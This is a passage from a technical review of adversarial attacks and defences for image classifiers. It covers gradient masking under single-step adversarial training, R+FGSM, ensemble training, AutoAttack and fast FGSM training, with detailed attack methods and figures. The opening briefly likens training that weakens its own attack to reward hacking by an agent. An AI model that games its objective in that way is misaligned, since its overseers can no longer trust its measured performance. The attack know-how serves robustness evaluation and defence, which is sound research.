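Training doesn't distinguish between these solutions because it measures the loss only at the image the attack produces. The weights determine both how the network classifies that image and, through the gradient, which image the attack produces. Training can therefore lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer didn't intend.

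The second solution is a form of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues looked for it in two networks trained on least-likely-class attacks, one from Kurakin and colleagues and an Inception-ResNet v2 that they trained themselves.

On 1,000 test images, a single step reached 19% of the largest achievable loss for an undefended Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The true maximum is unknown, so these percentages use the loss reached by an iterative attack as an estimate.

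They then compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity fell from 0.13 in the undefended network to 0.02 in the trained one, so the single step had lost most of its useful information. Although 0.13 is low, it is far above the 0.002 or so that is typical for two random perturbations of a 299-by-299 colour image.

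Vanishing gradients can't explain this, because the trained network's loss was steeper at the original image than the undefended network's. The average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The slope was misleading because it changed sharply within a short distance of the image. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that it curved tightly close to the image and rose more broadly in another direction, which they had taken from a different network's gradient.

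For each of 500 correctly classified images, a further test searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. When ε was 10 or more, the trained network had no such perturbations for about 80% of the images. For most of the others it had at least 90, so it was far from robust on the images where gradient-aligned perturbations still fooled it.

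Training weakened the perturbations computed on the network. They caused an error rate of 36.4% on an undefended Inception v3, compared with 43.8% for perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4. These measurements also rule out the simpler explanation that the network had only learned to resist one strong attack, since its perturbations would then have remained strong against other networks.

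Gradient masking is separate from label leaking. The ImageNet networks masked their gradients even though the attacks they trained on did not use the true label. Tramèr and colleagues found the same on MNIST when they trained on FGSM with the predicted class. The loss FGSM reached fell from 17% and 25% of the maximum to 0% in two convolutional networks, and from 49% to 16% in a fully connected network, which stayed closer to linear.

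*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracks a loss ratio while training a small MNIST network. The ratio indicates whether the attack still produces harmful perturbations. It rises at first and then falls rapidly, after which training continues without useful adversarial examples.

### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading slope is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attack can avoid it by measuring the gradient a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM first moves every input value up or down at random by α, then takes an FGSM step with the rest of the budget:

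x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

Here z is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The attack computes the gradient at x′ instead of x, and still computes only one gradient. The least-likely-class version subtracts the second step and replaces y with the least likely class.

With ε = 16 and α = 8, the random step in R+FGSM changes a pixel value of 100 to 92 or 108. The gradient step then moves it by another 8, to 84, 100 or 116, and about half the values return to where they began. If the loss were linear, R+FGSM would raise it by only half as much as FGSM on average, because the random step would contribute nothing. Any advantage over FGSM therefore has to come from a better gradient at the randomly shifted point.

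Tramèr and colleagues measured these error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/256 on the 0-to-1 scale and α = ε/2. Every attack in the table aims for the least likely class, and the clean error rates cover the full test set:

| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | Inception v3, trained | Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | Inception-ResNet v2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
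| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, the ordinary single-step attack added 4.6 percentage points to the clean error rate. The same attack added 14.3 points when computed on Inception v4, without access to the target's weights. Adding the random step raised the increase to 42.8 points. Testing with only the ordinary single-step attack would have missed about nine tenths of the additional errors that the version with the random step could cause.

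A random step followed by a gradient step also caused more errors in this network than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradient at the clean image was worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps caused more errors.

R+FGSM was also stronger than FGSM on the undefended networks, so the gradient at the clean image is less than ideal for an attack even without adversarial training. However, R+FGSM transfers less well. Examples computed on Inception v4 caused an error rate of 31.4% on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 36.3% for FGSM.

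Tramèr and colleagues tried training on R+FGSM on MNIST and reached more than 90% accuracy under R+FGSM, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. Random starts proved more useful in later work on fast adversarial training.

### Borrowing the perturbations from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks. It works as follows:

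1. Train several ordinary networks and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, pick either the network in training or one of the frozen networks at random.
3. Compute single-step perturbations on the chosen network and apply them to half the batch.
4. Update only the network in training.

The network can't weaken perturbations that come from frozen weights, so it has to learn to classify the perturbed images. The frozen networks' gradients also never change, so a developer can compute them once for the whole training set. Each batch then takes less computation on average than in ordinary single-step training, although the ImageNet networks needed more epochs (passes through the training set) to converge.

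Tramèr and colleagues tested the results with transfer attacks from networks they had kept out of training. The last column gives the highest error rate that any of these attacks caused at ε = 16/256:

| Target network | Clean error | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
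| Inception v3, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

With ensemble training, the worst transfer attack on Inception-ResNet v2 raised its error rate by less than 7 percentage points over the clean rate. Adding a third frozen network to the training of Inception v3 barely changed its robustness to transfer attacks but raised its error under the white-box single-step attack by 13 points, partly because it trained on fewer of its own perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues infer that ensemble training helps mainly by separating the attack from the network being trained, and that more varied perturbations add little.

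The gradients also became more informative. A single step on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks reached 13% and 18% of the largest loss that an iterative attack found, up from 7%. Two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step.

The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a defence contest at NIPS 2017, where the attackers had no access to its weights. It had almost no protection against attackers who had the weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that white-box iterative attacks and the random-step attack caused about as many errors on ensemble-trained networks as on the single-step-trained Inception v3. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports the lowest accuracy across a set of white-box targeted attacks with up to ten steps at ε = 16/255. This was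 1.3% with ensemble training, 1.5% with Kurakin and colleagues' training and 0.7% with no defence.

The resistance to transfer attacks depended on which networks the attacker used. Tramèr and colleagues had proved a bound on the error from future transfer attacks, but only for attacks that are not much stronger on average than those in training. Kannan and colleagues computed iterative perturbations on a network trained on multi-step attacks, and these reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. Na and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on single-step attacks had 55.8% accuracy against iterative perturbations from an undefended network, but only 28.5% against those from another network trained in the same way.

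Na and colleagues based their defence, cascade adversarial training, on that pattern. It adds iterative perturbations computed on an already defended network. At ε = 4, it raised accuracy under the basic iterative method from 9.2% to 33.4%, while ensemble training reached 21.1%. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 fell from the inflated 95.2% to 66.7%. Reduced label leaking probably explains part of that fall, so a network can be more robust even though it scores lower under FGSM.

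Transfer attacks have since improved. Dong and colleagues showed that attacking several networks at once also works against adversarially trained ImageNet models. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, combined gradients from four undefended networks, including an Inception v3. At ε = 8/255, half the largest perturbation used in training, their attack succeeded 83.7% of the time on the single-step-trained Inception v3 and 66% to 69% of the time on three ensemble-trained networks. It succeeded 80.9% of the time on an undefended Inception v4, so the single-step-trained network no longer showed an advantage, although having an Inception v3 among the source networks may have made that network easier to attack.

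Researchers still use these networks to test attacks. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) uses an adversarially trained Inception v3 and an ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 as its robust targets. Fooling them is weak evidence that an attack can defeat a modern defence.

### Recognising masked gradients

The networks trained on single-step attacks learned to mask their gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences whose design masks gradients, for example by including an operation with no useful derivative or by transforming the input at random. Seven of the nine defences it studied from one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

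Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- single-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- transfer attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss;
- a larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.

Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 clearly shows the second sign, with 36.3% error under the transferred step and 26.6% under the white-box one. The first sign is easier to miss because, although one gradient after a random step did better than two gradients without the random step, the full iterative attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. The masking mainly affected the gradient at the clean image, and an attack that took enough small steps got past it. The last sign is of little use with FGSM because the attack can overshoot.

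An attacker can also fool a model without using its gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack that queries the target model, trains a substitute network on its outputs and runs FGSM on the substitute. The review lists training on FGSM examples among the gradient-masking defences that this attack defeats.

Iterative attacks can also overestimate the robustness of a model with masked gradients if they stop too early. Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar class scores to the clean and attacked versions of an image, and reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks at ε = 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the published models and reduced accuracy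 to 0.6%. The loss was bumpy around some images, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues told them that the original figure came from different, unreleased models.

Recent cases have other causes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies ballot-image classifiers so confident that floating-point rounding makes their gradients exactly zero. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before classifying it. One withstood 400 steps of PGD at a high ε, but replacing its gradient with random noise made little difference to the result, which suggests that the gradient carried no useful information.

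Researchers still detect gradient masking by comparing attacks. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector's gradients are informative because white-box attacks affect it strongly and transfer attacks hardly affect it. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model tested except one, and the paper concludes that this one masks its gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

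For ImageNet classifiers, researchers have moved to stronger attacks at smaller perturbation budgets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluates its robust models with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at ε = 4/255. Training on iterative attacks at this scale still takes a lot of computation, so *Generalist++* (2025) trains with 3 steps of PGD instead of 10 in its ImageNet experiments.

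## Measuring the robustness of networks trained with projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on a single-step attack. The networks learned to defeat that attack, so testing with it overstated their accuracy by 72 percentage points at ε = 16. Mądry and colleagues instead trained their networks on projected gradient descent (PGD), which a network can't weaken as easily. Their networks therefore give a fairer idea of how far the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) overstates robustness when gradients are mostly sound. The overstatement is about 6 percentage points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, although the MNIST network is a less clear-cut case than it first appeared.

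### Training on the worst perturbation PGD can find

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of training as

minimise, over the weights, the average of max L(x + δ, y)

PGD finds a perturbation that approximately maximizes the loss, and training then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. The justification is Danskin's theorem. If δ is the worst perturbation, a change in the weights that lowers the loss at x + δ also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because networks with ReLU units are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

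A network has to be large enough for PGD training to work. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image the same class, although they could learn to classify clean images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a ResNet ten times wider.

### What FGSM missed

They then attacked the finished networks with full access to the weights, using ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

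| Data | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
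| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

FGSM is enough to show that training with projected gradient descent worked. The same MNIST architecture trained on clean images was 99.2% accurate without an attack and 6.4% accurate under FGSM, so the attack clearly distinguishes the two networks.

FGSM measured robustness less well on MNIST than the 6-point gap suggests. Its single gradient lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, about a third of the 9.5-point drop from the heaviest PGD run. On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered accuracy by 31.2 points, three quarters of the 41.5-point drop from the heaviest run. Seven steps of PGD produced 90% of that CIFAR-10 drop, so the first few extra gradients lowered accuracy much more per gradient than the later ones.

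FGSM misses some adversarial perturbations because it only moves in directions that a linear approximation predicts will raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations with a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, which the approximation predicts would lower the loss. They also found that PGD runs from different random starts reached peaks with similar loss that were far apart, at angles of about 90 degrees. One start can therefore fail on an image where another succeeds. On MNIST, going from 1 start to 20 lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD by 2.5 percentage points.

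### Large and small perturbation budgets

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on FGSM examples. At large ε, these networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, which the researchers identify as label leaking. The networks did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. At smaller ε, the loss around an image is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against.

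In an earlier experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015, *DeepFool*) also found that training on FGSM examples could make a network worse. They trained existing networks for five more epochs on perturbed images only, with FGSM's ε set to the smallest value that fooled a network on 90% of images. The test error of one CIFAR-10 network rose from 11.5% to 21.2% with FGSM examples, but fell to 11.2% with examples from their own attack, which uses much smaller perturbations. Training on their own perturbations at two or three times the original size also made the network less robust, so the excessive size of the FGSM perturbations is a likely cause of the harm.

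Large budgets also make FGSM unreliable as a test. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that tested a defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. But when ε is 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier gives the same answer for every such square, and if there are ten equally common classes, that answer is right for only a tenth of the images. The true robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%, which is at least 60 points below the reported figure.

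FGSM also overestimates the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attacked it at ε = 0.5, which is just large enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. The network's accuracy was 39% under FGSM and 0% under the basic iterative method.

### Four stronger attacks

PGD, like FGSM, perturbs the input within a fixed ε, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. AutoAttack includes attacks of both kinds.

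| Attack | What it optimises | Cost per image | Settings to choose | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The loss, in one linear step | 1 gradient | ε | One image, changed by ε |
| PGD | The loss, within ε | Steps × starts; 7 to 2,000 gradients in the tests above | ε, step size, steps, restarts | The most damaging image it found within ε |
| DeepFool | The size of the perturbation | Usually under 3 steps, each with a gradient for every class considered | Number of classes, overshoot, maximum steps | An image just past the decision boundary |
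| Carlini-Wagner | A weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the true class's lead | Often thousands of gradients | Confidence, learning rate, steps, range of weightings | A small perturbation that changes the answer with the chosen confidence |
| AutoAttack | Two losses within ε, the size of the perturbation, and a random search | At least 1,900 gradients and 5,000 further forward passes for an image that resists | The norm and ε | Whether any of its four attacks fooled the model |

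For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest way to change the answer is a straight line to the decision boundary. Its length is the classifier's output divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies this to a neural network by treating it as linear at the current image, moving the image to the predicted boundary, and repeating until the answer changes. With more than two classes, each step moves to the boundary predicted to be nearest. Finally, DeepFool multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the image past the boundary.

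DeepFool can also measure size by the ℓ∞ norm. Each step then moves every value by the same amount in a signed direction, as FGSM does, but DeepFool calculates the amount:

step size = (lead of the current class) / (sum of the absolute gradient entries of that lead)

If the lead is 0.071 and its gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.01), the absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to 0.71, so the step size is 0.071/0.71 = 0.1. FGSM would stop halfway to the predicted boundary with ε = 0.05 and go three times the distance to it with ε = 0.3.

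On four small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ε FGSM needed to get 90% of images misclassified was 1.9 to 3 times DeepFool's average ℓ∞ perturbation. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which had to use one ε for all images, while DeepFool fitted the size to each image. DeepFool took 4 to 10 times as long as FGSM. It is also greedy, so it may miss a smaller perturbation, and the distance it reports is only an upper bound on the minimum. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that users can't choose which wrong class DeepFool produces.

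Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that tracking a defence with a coarse attack can be misleading. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each epoch. Robustness measured with DeepFool fell after the first epoch, but the FGSM measurements failed to detect this drop and exaggerated the later improvement.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks, so the defence had stopped only weaker attacks.

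The best-known version minimises the perturbation's squared Euclidean length plus a constant times the true class's lead over the best other class. It tries several values of the constant, because perturbations don't work if it is too small and are larger than necessary if it is too large. Nine values with 1,000 steps each would take 9,000 gradients. The confidence setting sets how far ahead the wrong class must be before the attack stops trying to increase its lead.

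Mądry and colleagues use "CW" for an attack that optimises Carlini and Wagner's loss with PGD at a fixed ε, which takes less computation than the original Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST, it left 94.0% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 93.2% for ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, it left 46.8% after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% for ordinary PGD after 20. A table entry for "CW" may therefore describe either the original attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation, or a variant of PGD.

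*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD, part of the paper's AutoAttack ensemble, adjusts the step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and more often after that. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if, since the last check, fewer than 75% of the steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed.

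The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the class scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.67. Multiply them by 1,000 and the classifier gives the same answers, but the probability rounds to 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so FGSM would leave the image alone and PGD would never move from its starting point. Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio:

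DLR = −(true class's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

It is −0.5 for scores of 3, 2 and 1, and still −0.5 for scores of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR with nine wrong classes, and two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, as DeepFool does. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, using the model's scores but no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein fixed the settings for every dataset and model, so a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

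Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random component. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. That model's developers had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image.

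The variety of attacks matters as much as the number of gradients. One CIFAR-10 model was 89.48% accurate under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% accurate under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. FAB and Square Attack also each failed by more than 50 points on other models.

Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' networks had an accuracy of 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, each within 2 points of the lowest PGD result from 2017. The clean accuracies differ slightly from the 2017 ones, so the weights may not be identical. Compared with AutoAttack's results, FGSM's figures are too high by about 7 points on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10.

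### When FGSM does better than an iterative attack

Athalye and colleagues suggest that an iterative attack that does less damage than FGSM at the same ε has probably become stuck at a local maximum. Whether the cause is poor settings or masked gradients, a researcher should fix the iterative attack before reporting results. FGSM can also succeed on individual images where PGD fails, so it makes sense to count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

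*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) works through this check and Athalye and colleagues' four others for a new defence on small images:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| One step against many | 76.31% accuracy under one step of PGD, 43.65% under 20 |
| Transfer against white-box | 59.17% under transferred PGD, 43.65% under white-box PGD |
| No limit on the perturbation | 0% at ε = 255/255 |
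| Random search where PGD failed | No adversarial examples among 100 random points per image |
| Larger ε | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at ε = 8, 16, 32 and 64 (0 to 255) |

The results are all in the expected direction, but two of the checks are weaker than they look. A single step of PGD usually covers only part of the perturbation budget, so a full FGSM step would be a stricter comparison. The random search test used only 100 points, while Athalye and colleagues recommend at least 100,000.

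Passing the first check doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, since Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks would have passed it too. A model whose gradients round to zero could pass or fail almost by chance, because neither attack has a usable gradient to follow.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe an exception in which FGSM beat PGD on a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and learned to separate two flat sheets of points, a distance of 2 apart, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 1. The ideal boundary therefore ran halfway between the sheets, where the largest allowed perturbation could just reach it.

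FGSM moved the test points straight to that boundary. PGD moved them partly sideways along the sheet, so they ended up closer to where they began. This happened because training had made the gradient almost zero everywhere except near the boundary. On the sheets, the tiny gradient still pointed toward the boundary, but just off them it curved sideways. FGSM takes a full step however small the gradient is, so it needed only the gradient's direction at the starting point. The basic iterative method, which also ignores the gradient's size, got close to the boundary as well. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the network had overfitted to the particular form of PGD used in training.

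This explanation doesn't carry over directly to the MNIST network. PGD takes signed steps there, so it ignores the size of the gradient just as FGSM does, yet it lowered accuracy more than FGSM in every white-box test. FGSM was stronger in one MNIST comparison, in which Mądry and colleagues computed the perturbations on a network with a different architecture. Accuracy was 95.4% under FGSM and 96.4% under 40 steps of PGD, which fits the tendency of iterative attacks to overfit to the network they are computed on. When the perturbations came from a separately trained copy of the same network, PGD was slightly stronger, with accuracy at 96.0% compared with 96.8% under FGSM.

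Still, there is some evidence that gradient-based attacks miss damaging perturbations on the MNIST network. In Croce and Hein's test, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reduced it to 90.6%, compared with 93.2% for one run of 40-step PGD. Their method was even simpler than Square Attack. They moved each test image towards every other test image as far as ε allowed and checked whether the network's classification changed. Athalye and colleagues had judged that this kind of training doesn't mask gradients. That looks about right for CIFAR-10, where Square Attack left the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network 9 points higher than the gradient-based attacks did, but too generous for MNIST.

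### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is now the usual minimum test for a new defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust image classifiers. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses both AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Croce and Hein never claimed that AutoAttack was sufficient on its own. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues also ask for adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of how a particular defence works and so can't be supplied by a fixed set of attacks.

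Researchers increasingly report robustness at several values of ε. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) runs AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, while many papers use only 8/255.

FGSM is still used to compare undefended models, because AutoAttack can be too strong to distinguish between them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Two of the training setups it examined seemed to improve robustness under FGSM and PGD but made no difference under AutoAttack, although these differences were not statistically significant. Weaker attacks can reveal differences between fragile models, but some of those differences may be poor predictors of how the models would fare against a determined attacker.

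The simplest way to reduce the computation a strong test needs is to run it on fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies AutoAttack to 1,024 images. For a model with about 50% robust accuracy, chance alone can move the result by 3 points either way. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images, cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and leaves out FAB. Using fewer images and steps cuts the number of Auto-PGD gradients to a tenth of the usual number. The results are about 0.5% higher than the RobustBench scores, a far smaller error than FGSM's 12 points on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* points to Minimum-Margin Attack, which aims to give reliable estimates with much less computation.

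*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce PGD's computation without losing accuracy. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each PGD step depends only on the current image, so an attack that returns to an earlier perturbation will repeat the same loop forever and never succeed. The paper's version of PGD stores a short code for each perturbation and stops when one recurs or when the attack fools the model. Several popular software libraries make neither check and run every step.

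In tests of 12 adversarially trained models with up to 1,000 steps per image, robust accuracy was identical with and without early stopping. Early stopping removed about 90% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth. It removed the most, 96%, on CIFAR models, but less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 models, where the attack rarely fell into loops.

On a robust ConvNeXt-L for ImageNet, the attack took an average of 69 steps per correctly classified image and left 58.15% accuracy at ε = 4/255. For all but one of the ImageNet models, PGD came within 1% of the RobustBench figure, which takes thousands of passes per image to compute. The gap was larger on the smaller images of CIFAR-10 (up to 3%) and CIFAR-100 (up to 7%).

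Doldo and colleagues go further and argue that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. That claim is doubtful. For one CIFAR-10 network, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with five restarts, while Croce and Hein measured 61.74% with the same loss, the same ε and a single run of 100 steps. More restarts can't make an attack that much weaker, so the difference probably comes from how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD.

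In their tests, PGD typically needed only three steps on images where it succeeded, both for the robust models and for an undefended ResNet-50. On ConvNeXt-L, those images took about 1% of all the steps, and the rest went to images where PGD failed. A tester could run FGSM first and use a stronger attack only on the images where FGSM fails. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 36% of the correctly classified images would then not need the slower attack. But if the slower attack is PGD that stops at its first success, running FGSM first saves only about two gradient computations on each image where FGSM succeeds and wastes one on each image where it fails.

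## Fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and its sudden collapse

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on perturbations that took seven gradients each. FGSM takes one, but most researchers had given up on training with it because the resulting networks resisted few attacks other than FGSM. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it by changing where the step begins. Their main table shows how fast FGSM training can be and how a small change to the step can make it fail.

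### A random start and one step

The idea came from "free" adversarial training, a method by Shafahi and colleagues that also takes full FGSM steps but starts each one from the perturbation left over from the previous update. It produced robust networks, while plain FGSM training did not. A perturbation made for one batch of images is hardly a sensible starting point for the next, so Wong and colleagues guessed that any nonzero start would help. For each batch, their method works as follows:

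1. Draw a starting change η for every input value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + η.
3. Take one signed step of size α and clip the total change to within ε:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)), −ε, ε)

4. Update the weights to lower the loss at x + δ.

With ε = 8 and α = 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel with an original value of 100 and a positive gradient might start at 103. The step takes it to 113, and clipping brings it back to 108. If it starts at 94, it ends at 104, halfway between the original value and the limit. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM also starts from a random point, but it shifts every value up or down by the same amount and then takes a shorter gradient step.

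Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts, or 500 gradients per image. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| FGSM, start from previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 min |
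| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | not given | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

Every FGSM run in the table took about 12 minutes, but robust accuracy ranged from zero to 46.06%. The two networks that failed were as accurate on ordinary images as the others, so clean accuracy cannot be used to detect the failure. In a finer sweep of step sizes, robust accuracy rose until α reached 10/255 and was zero above 11/255, so the best step size was close to ones that fail.

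Wong and colleagues tested whether FGSM training had merely taught networks to defeat PGD as well, a reasonable suspicion given the method's history. They used MNIST networks small enough for exact verification, which proves for each image whether any damaging perturbation exists. At ε = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, 96.8% of images were provably safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The CIFAR-10 networks are too large for such proofs, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, ran AutoAttack on their own random-start networks. Accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 42.80%, compared with 45.10% against the PGD attack. That drop is typical of sound defences, so the robustness is real when the training works.

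### How much time it saves

Training took 12.2 minutes with FGSM and 68.8 minutes with PGD, on the same graphics card and with the same network. Both runs also used a cyclic learning rate, which steadily raises and then lowers the size of the weight updates, and mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits. These two techniques came from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training.

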